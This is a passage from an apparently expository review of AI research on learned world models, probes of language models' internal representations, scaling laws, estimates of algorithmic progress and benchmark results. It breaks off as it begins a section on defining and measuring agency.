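$$L_\pi = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

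The first two terms make the policy choose disappointing actions less often and successful ones more often. The last term penalises the policy for moving far from the policy that imitates people. Without a restraint like this, a policy can exploit errors in the world model, such as a predicted diamond that wouldn't exist in the game.

Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in 1,000 one-hour games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, usually got no further than sticks, which it made in 53% of games.

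Two comparisons show more directly than these totals that learning to predict the game helped the agent play it. When Hafner and colleagues trained a policy purely by imitation, it performed better starting from the world model's representations than from Gemma 3's, although Gemma 3 was trained with much more data and computation. Training the policy further on sequences generated by the world model improved it again, most of all on the hardest items.

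However, the researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of subtasks leading to a diamond, such as gathering one material and then crafting the next tool. The agent had to carry out each in turn, but it did not work out the sequence itself. The world model covers only 9.6 seconds of history, and items in its predicted inventory sometimes change for no reason.

The model's knowledge of actions did carry over to unfamiliar places. Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, which look very different from its ordinary landscape. Hafner and colleagues trained one model on video from all three, but supplied the players' actions only for the ordinary landscape. Those actions gave 76% of the improvement in predicting the other two dimensions that a full set of actions would have given, by one measure of image accuracy, and 80% by another. The model still needed video of the new places,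 and its predictions of the Nether were poor when training included none. The test measured only prediction, so it doesn't show that an agent could play well there.

### Predicting representations

Dreamer 4 learns its latent states by reconstructing images. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, considers this wasteful. An accurate image of a tree in the wind requires the position of every leaf, which nobody can predict and a robot seldom needs. He proposes joint-embedding prediction, in which a network predicts a representation of the missing part of a scene rather than its pixels.

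Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built such a system at Meta, with LeCun among them. They trained it on over a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. An encoder E turns the visible part x into vectors, and a predictor P estimates the vectors for the hidden part:

$$L = \lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

Here y is the complete clip, Δ marks the position of the hidden patches, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The loss counts only the hidden patches. An encoder that turned every clip into zeros would make prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, the researchers calculate the target with Ē, a slowly changing average of past versions of the encoder, and training doesn't adjust the target to match the predictor's output.

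At this stage the system predicts hidden parts of videos but does not take actions into account. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. Given the current image and a movement, the new predictor predicts the representation of the next image, so it meets the definition of a world model.

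To choose a movement, the system needs a picture of the desired result. It encodes the picture as z_goal and searches for the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where s is the arm's position and z represents the current image. For example, if z_goal were (5, 2) and three candidate movements led to predictions of (4, 2), (5, 5) and (1, 1), the distances would be 1, 3 and 5, so the first movement is best. The real search samples hundreds of random movements, keeps the best, samples new ones around them, and repeats this several times. The robot then makes one movement, takes a new picture, and starts again. No reward and no policy are involved.

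Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy pretrained on more than a million recorded robot movements and then trained further on the same kind of arm. Each figure combines 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
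| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These results are good for so little robot data, but 20 trials give only a rough estimate. The robot also succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, even though placing it requires grasping it first, so the tests must differ in more than difficulty. For picking and placing, for example, people gave the robot three pictures, which showed the object in its grip, near its destination and in its final place.

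In a second comparison, the same search used Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia that the researchers had adapted to take actions. Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose each action and failed every pick-and-place trial. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds while trying ten times as many candidate actions, and it placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. This supports LeCun's view that predicting representations takes less computation than generating video. But both searches looked only one movement ahead, so the comparison provides little evidence about long-range planning.

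Planning further ahead is hard for two reasons. Errors accumulate, because each prediction starts from the last one. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, all 100 steps in a sequence would be right only 37% of the time. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Assran and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

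### Predicting video and action together

The broadest transfer by a robot with an explicit predictor comes from a design that LeCun's argument would count as wasteful. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built DreamZero at Nvidia from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It produces a short video of the task going as instructed, along with the movements that would make it happen. The objective divides into two parts:

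$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{instruction}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}, \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video})$$

One network learns both parts together. After each set of movements, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so prediction errors don't build up.

DreamZero predicts the desired future and then infers the action, whereas Dreamer 4 starts with an action and predicts what will follow. DreamZero therefore doesn't strictly fit the definition at the start of this section, although it has clearly learned a good deal about how the world changes.

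Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of data from a two-armed robot that people controlled in homes, shops and offices. They then tested it with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. On tasks that resembled its training, it completed an average of 62.2% of each task, compared with 27.4% for the best competing model. The competing models go directly from images and instructions to movements, and had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. On ten kinds of task that were not in DreamZero's training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5% and 16.3%.

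These averages include partial credit, so they are higher than the rates of complete success. On a different robot arm, DreamZero scored 49% for progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5% of its attempts. The highest completion rate among its competitors was 12.5%. Most failures began when DreamZero generated a wrong video, which the robot then followed accurately.

DreamZero also adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of recorded movement. But the main comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting the future. DreamZero started from a network trained on vast amounts of video, while its competitors started from models trained on still images and text, so the extra video may account for much of the gain.

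*World Action Planner*, another 2026 system, keeps the action as an input. It combines a vision-language model with a learned world model and the robot's own controller. The researchers trained the world model in simulation and adapted it to a real scene using data from ten failed attempts. They support the claim of transfer with examples of predicted camera views, which show that the model can predict views of the new scene but not how reliably those predictions lead to good decisions.

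### Whether language models already contain world models

None of these systems learned from text alone, but text also records actions and their results. Zhu points out that predicting the next word can train several abilities at once. A network has to predict a consequence to complete "She let go of the glass and it", and infer an action to complete "The glass broke because she". Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a stronger claim in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, that language models already have a very good world model, though nobody understands how it works.

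The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and it learned to name legal moves almost without error. They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal state. The probes were wrong for under 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when they read from an untrained transformer.

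A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the transformer's internal state, for instance so that it represented a black disc as white. The transformer's next move was then usually legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that position. This shows that it used its record of the board to choose moves. That record represents only the present state, but the transformer updated it with every move, which in Othello amounts to predicting the next state.

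In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a more complicated setting than Othello, which has 64 squares and simple rules. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the models learned to give valid directions nearly every time. The researchers then tested whether the models had learned a correct map. A model with such a map should allow the same onward turns after any two routes to the same corner, and should distinguish between routes that end at different corners. The models often failed these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that don't exist and some that would have to pass over others.

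The faulty map caused failures when a journey departed from the usual pattern. When the experimenters forced a detour at about 1% of turns, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random wandering handled detours far better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because its training data included many more wrong turns and recoveries. In robotics, Ye and colleagues similarly found that DreamZero learned more from varied recordings than from the same number of hours of repeated demonstrations.

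Vafa and another group of colleagues applied the same idea to physics in 2025. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted future positions well. They then gave it some examples of gravitational force and had it predict the rest. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formula that best fit the transformer's predictions looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. The transformer had learned to predict orbits without learning how gravity produces them.

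These transformers were small and trained only on moves, turns or orbits, so their failures may not apply to large language models, which also train on physics textbooks and maps. But tests have found gaps in larger models too. Scientific American cites a 2025 benchmark on which vision-language models did little better than chance at distinguishing paths of motion. The strongest systems have changed since then. GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules while playing ARC-AGI-3's games, and these amount to an explicit world model in text. They reveal less about what the weights contain, because Astra, unlike the taxi models, could test its rules.

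Language models probably contain partial world models of uneven quality. Correct predictions about ordinary cases are poor evidence of a complete world model. Cases in which someone does something unusual provide better evidence, because the most common continuation of the text then differs from what would really happen.

### The dispute over the term

Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says there is no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. It describes how Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose company generates 3D scenes, separates systems that draw images, systems that predict changes of state and systems that propose actions. Only those that predict changes of state fit the definition used here. Zhu defines the term broadly enough to include a learned representation of an environment's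 structure, so the Othello transformer would qualify even if it never predicted anything.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complained in 2025 that "world model" is a vague term and that people argue over whether language models have one without agreeing on what would count. She discusses a later analysis of the Othello transformer, which found that it tracked the board with a large collection of local rules, each covering a few squares and moves. Even if Li's experiments are right, these rules may still fall short of what some people mean by a model, which is something compact that also applies to new cases. Mitchell's complaint is justified, and it is a good reason to ask for a particular test, such as a detour, instead of arguing over the label.

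LeCun argues that a system cannot plan unless it can predict the consequences of its actions, and that this ability is therefore essential to intelligence. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, quotes him as saying that any house cat can plan highly complex actions. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun believes that language models will not lead to real intelligence. He has a financial interest in the argument, since he raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models (Dina, 2026).

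Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and that recommending them is "about as novel and ingenious as suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics". The early models were mostly written by hand, so learning one from a million hours of video is an advance, but it may not be enough. Russell points out that a model with a single level of detail makes planning impossible in practice, since nobody could plan a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle movements. People plan at many levels, from booking a flight to pressing a key.

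The robot and game results support him. In every case, the learned model handled seconds of movement, while people supplied the larger plan. Dreamer 4 needed a list of subtasks, V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of intermediate goals, and DreamZero needed a verbal instruction for each task.

LeCun also compares language models with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has learned mostly by watching. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than sixty times as many hours of video and grasped a cup in 13 of 20 trials. The model's hours of video and the child's waking hours are only roughly comparable, because a child, like Held and Hein's walking kittens, also learns by acting.

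His basic point about prediction is probably right, and Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a version of it in 2025 for agents that can reach a wide enough range of goals. But a network can learn to predict consequences without a separate part built to do so. Experiments will have to determine whether engineers need to add one.

### How broad the competence is

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compares the two approaches on a test of robot skills. GPT-6 Astra, which had received no training for the robot or the tasks, controlled two simulated arms in RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks. At each turn it received three camera images and chose where the hands should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. The paper compares Astra's success rates with those of 40 specialised robot policies. The table includes DM0.5, which was the best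 of these policies, and OpenWAM-α, a world action model of the same general type as DreamZero.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | OpenWAM-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 9.1% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 25.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 9.3% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** | **11.9%** |

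Astra had the highest average, and its lead comes from tasks that depend on understanding what to do. It solved an equation with blocks in 40% of trials, while no specialised policy ever succeeded. It did badly when the movement was difficult, building a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. On long sequences, OpenWAM-α did three times as well as Astra. An ordinary policy, which does not predict the future, did better still, at 32.3%, so prediction does not explain OpenWAM-α's advantage over Astra.

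Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one advantage over the specialised policies, a written description of each task and of how the benchmark awards points. The result also depends heavily on the model, since GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of trials with the same controls. Astra's network may well predict the effects of its movements, but nobody has examined it for such predictions.

No explicit world model has yet shown broad competence across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Developers have tested these models on games and physical tasks, where the models learn useful things from little labelled data and apply some of them in new environments. Nobody has shown that such a model makes a system better at mathematics, writing or understanding other people. Even in robotics, the model with the widest range of skill on RoboDojo is a general-purpose one without a separate predictor, and it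 still fails more than three-quarters of its trials.

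## Whether gains come from added parts or from scale

GPT-6 Astra's lead over specialised robot policies suggests that a large enough general-purpose network makes added parts unnecessary. The main support for that view is scaling laws, formulas that predict how a network's errors shrink as developers use more computation to train it.

### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling law for language models in 2020. They found that the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, falls as a power of the training computation C. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives their fitted formula:

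$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constant C_c is 310 million petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the computation done by a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Increasing training computation a hundredfold, from 3.1 to 310 petaflop/s-days, lowers the ratio in brackets from 100 million to 1 million, the loss from 2.51 to 2.00, and the model's perplexity from about 12 to about 7. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

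Later laws add a floor E, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write

$$L(C) = E + A\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\gamma}$$

where C₀ is a reference budget and researchers fit A and γ to their results. A new part that lowers A saves roughly the same share of computation at every size. One that raises γ saves more as models grow. Suppose two designs perform equally at some budget, with exponents of 0.050 and 0.055 and no floor. Once the better design has 1,000 times that budget, the other needs twice as much computation to match it, and after a millionfold increase it needs four times as much. A researcher who compared them only at the starting budget would see no difference.

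Most improvements to training don't seem to change the scaling exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* cites one comparison of optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights) in which all the exponents were between 0.049 and 0.051.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

A year before Kaplan's paper, Richard Sutton argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. The chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton says that building in knowledge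 always helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a method that scales does better.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, and recommends building in methods that can find those contents. People often cite the essay as proof that architecture doesn't matter or that larger language models will be enough, but it supports neither claim. Sutton notes without complaint that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. He also wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", an aim that gives little support to training on the written record of human discoveries.

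By this standard, a memory that the network learns to use and a world model learned from video are acceptable, but a harness written by hand for one game is not. The harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 on one ARC-AGI-3 game but was useless on another is a small example of the lesson.

Sutton's essay relies on stories about successful methods, some of which are less clear-cut than he suggests. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, judged chess positions by about 8,000 features that its engineers designed with help from grandmasters. Genewein and colleagues object that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess. In their account, breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, for example with learned estimates of which positions are promising. More computation helps only if a method can use it, and finding such a method takes research.

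### Changing one part at a time

We cannot tell from history how much of the gains came from new designs and how much from bigger computers, because the two arrived together. A fair test would use the same data and the same amount of computation to train two networks that differ in only one part. Each network would need separate tuning, because settings that suit one may handicap the other, and the comparison would need to be repeated at several sizes. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a 2023 study of ten language-model architectures whose ranking changed with scale, so a test at a single size can be misleading.

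Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on depth, the number of layers that process each token. In some of their networks, a central group of layers processes the text more than once, and the researchers add further passes partway through training, which they call model growth. They also tested a small "boundary operator", which rescales the network's running state between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early group. Each comparison isolated one change, and they fitted a separate training recipe to each design.

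At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.25 times as much computation to match the one with the operator. It needed 1.36 times as much to match a growing network that reused one set of weights for every pass, and 1.55 times as much to match one with separate weights for each pass. All three advantages increased with the budget. To check the trend, Chen and colleagues trained a network with 7.4 billion parameters on eight times the largest budget they had used to fit the curves. Its loss matched their prediction, and its advantage over a standard transformer was 1.8-fold. They project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ operations, though that is a long extrapolation.

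The same network matched a 2020 version of GPT-3 on a set of language tests with about a twentieth of the computation. Architecture explains only a small part of that reduction. If the new design reduces computation by a factor of 1.8 compared with a standard transformer trained in the same way, better data and training presumably account for the remaining factor of about 11.

Image input has come closer than memory or world models to a test that separates the effect of an added part from that of scale. Networks with and without a separate encoder scaled almost identically when both were trained from scratch. The evidence on memory is weaker because the experiments with Mela and Titan-Llama used only small models. Results from games and physical tasks cannot show whether a world model outperforms a larger language model on general ability.

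### Compute, data and algorithms

Other researchers try to separate the sources of past progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year, and their datasets by about 2.5. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved, cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Part of the growth in computation comes from the larger datasets, because training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

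The most widely used efficiency estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year. But their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, concludes that algorithms contributed less over the decade than the growth in computation did.

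*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested several years as possible turning points in the rate of progress and found a pronounced difference only for 2017, when the transformer appeared. For the other years, the speed-up was usually marginal. The paper found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration overall, though its method had too little statistical power to rule out a weaker one.

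Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small networks, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but a transformer with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Ho and colleagues' estimate implied a gain of about 22,000 times.

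Much of the difference appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the networks. The transformer's loss fell faster with computation than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew from a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. When they extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, gives another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements together give 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total.

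If this is right, asking whether a gain came from architecture or from scale is partly a mistake, because the transformer's value depends on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the largest architectural gain anyone has measured in language models, was also in part an improvement in memory within the context window. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state, whereas attention can access any earlier token. Chen and colleagues cite Kaplan's finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs by exploiting long contexts.

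The factor of 352 is much less certain than the direction of the effect. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post by Ho, points out that the study's LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The budget for 2023 is more than 100,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than theirs did.

Their experiments did not vary the data. Patel and Han (2026) varied it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining seven published model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the oldest data with the newest reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest reduced it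 by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because both recipes were transformers and the large architectural change had already happened by 2019. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on models. Many changes to the network are meant to stop very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a small experiment. Careful data filtering may also matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

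### Why the estimates disagree

Some estimates are far higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score falls 5 to 10 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least computation that any model has used to reach a given score, and how quickly that minimum falls. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.)

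| Estimate | What falls or improves | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from experiments and extrapolated | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Training computation at one small budget, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a model at a fixed score | 5 to 10 |
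| MIRI | Least training computation used for a fixed score | about 60 |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from measuring different things. Prices fall because of cheaper chips and competition as well as better algorithms. A developer who wants to match an existing model can also train a smaller one on its outputs, which researchers call distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. This saves computation for the second developer, but the 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even three well-known estimates that appear to agree, at around 3 or 4 times a year, describe three different processes, one of which concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

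The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

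Estimates from published models have another weakness, because the laboratories with the most computation may also have the best algorithms and data. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that Ho's own method could therefore overstate the rate of progress by a factor of up to nine, a criticism that Ho calls potentially devastating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, for lack of data to test this, and the experiments with LSTMs suggest that the assumption is wrong. Ho now guesses that software progress of all kinds, including better data and later training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

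For general competence, the ranking of causes is more useful than these numbers. Computation has contributed a great deal, better data have mattered more than most people assumed, and a very few changes to the network have had larger effects as models grew. But these studies measured performance on text prediction or short benchmark questions. A memory that lasts for months would barely affect such scores, so its absence from the list of causes is not evidence that it would be useless.

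### Two ceilings that did not hold

If present methods lack a necessary part, they should stall on some kinds of problem. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, seemed to pose such problems. ARC Prize released it in March 2025 and argued that solving it would take new methods, not just more computation. That May, François Chollet and colleagues reported that o3, one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models, had scored 3.0%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its model GPT-6 Astra.

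FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has a similar history. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems in the first version and expected that AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. Epoch AI added a harder tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

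The later test differed because Epoch AI had corrected the collection in June 2026, addressing errors in 42% of problems across all tiers and reducing Tier 4 to 43 problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect mathematician could still have scored 58%, so these errors explain little of the rise.

Neither result shows that size was responsible. Reasoning training probably explains a good deal, and it leaves the network's architecture unchanged. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve to the scores of successive GPT models to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its reasoning counterpart. They estimated about 9 times as much on doctoral-level science questions. Comparable estimates for Anthropic's Claude models centred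 on 10 times but ranged from 1 to 100, and about half of the effect came from letting the model think longer when answering. Reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

The timing also fits. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a change that roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. A fourth measure, built from unusual programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up, although it covers only about a year before reasoning models. Size and ability have also moved in opposite directions. Epoch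 AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis that points to heavier later training on a smaller model as the reason GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Scaffolds can also add a lot. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between its two harnesses. Outsiders cannot work out how much each ingredient contributed to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, because OpenAI would have to rerun the tests with one ingredient removed at a time. Models have passed the predicted ceilings, but ARC Prize may still have been right that new methods were needed, since reasoning models in 2026 learn and work differently from those of early 2025.

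### Whether new architecture is needed

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects present methods to get most of the way to human-like general competence. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he repeated a view he has held since 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors, including computation, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. He has a commercial stake in this view because Anthropic sells models built this way, but results on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath support it.

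A theoretical argument also supports this view. Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can run, considers every possible program and favours short ones, much as Legg and Hutter's score favours simple environments. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe it as the best possible method given unlimited computation and say there is evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Genewein and colleagues draw a similar connection, and think that adding components to today's approach, rather than replacing it, may lead to AGI. However, because the ideal assumes unlimited computation, it can't be used to estimate how much a real network would need, and reaching AGI with a feasible amount of computation might still require a different design.

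Every design builds in assumptions about what it will encounter. Ebtekar and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learner that beats chance in some environments must do worse than chance in others. Genewein and colleagues accordingly regard built-in assumptions as both a help and a limit. Convolutional networks for image recognition, for example, are built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that these networks beat transformers after training on about a million images, but that transformers did better after 300 million. The assumptions helped when there was too little data to learn the same patterns from, and became a restriction once there was enough. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports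 that matching such assumptions to a dataset is still largely trial and error, so nobody can calculate in advance which ones general competence requires.

Sutton thinks that language models start from the wrong place. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he says they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, a figure of speech more than a measurement, and that learning and having a goal are both central to a mind. A thought experiment from Genewein and colleagues supports his view better than that figure does. They imagine a modern network trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They doubt that it could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. People did get there, by proposing ideas and testing them against the world. Recent AI-generated proofs partly answer this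 doubt because they contain mathematics that nobody had written down, but a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

LeCun, who proposes predicting representations instead, also argues that generating text one token at a time is unreliable because errors accumulate, as they do in a world model's long plans. This assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. The argument now looks weaker, probably because reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. His complaint that text leaves out most of what an animal knows about the physical world remains more convincing. Astra, despite its ability in mathematics, succeeded in only 4% of RoboDojo's precision tasks.

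Patel (2025) raises a different objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observes that the companies pay for large numbers of training environments that teach models separate skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People learn such skills on the job, and he argues that this training would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learned like a person. The companies might reply that customers want the skills now, and that practice on enough separate tasks may itself produce a more general learner. The lack of speed-up on the unusual programming tasks gives some reason to doubt that such practice has done so yet.

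Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position between these camps. In December 2025 he said that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, although he suspected that one or two further breakthroughs would be necessary. He says today's systems lack memory and continual learning, among other things, yet he thinks AGI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029. That date is consistent with those gaps if the missing parts are within reach of current research, or if note files and longer context windows turn out to be good enough. A trial could check the second possibility by giving a model with fixed weights the same job for several months and comparing its improvement with that of a new employee.

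## What agency is and how it is tested for

An agent chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes. A river reaches the sea, but it doesn't flow downhill in order to get there. The main accounts of agency differ on what it means to choose an action in order to bring about an outcome, so general competence could bring agency in one sense of the word and not in another. Giving one model the same job for several months would test whether it learns, but not whether it pursues anything.

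### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set one of the lowest requirements for agency. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that we may attribute beliefs and goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Nobody could predict a good chess program's next move by tracing the current through its circuits, but if we assume that the program wants to win, we can work out which moves are good and expect one of them. Attributing a goal to a lectern doesn't help in this way. We could say that it wants to stay where it is, but we already expect it to stay there because it is heavy.

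Usefulness comes in degrees, so on this account agency does too. Dennett offered no way to measure it.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They take a candidate goal U, a function that gives every outcome a value, and ask how much better someone could predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it chooses at random:

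$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

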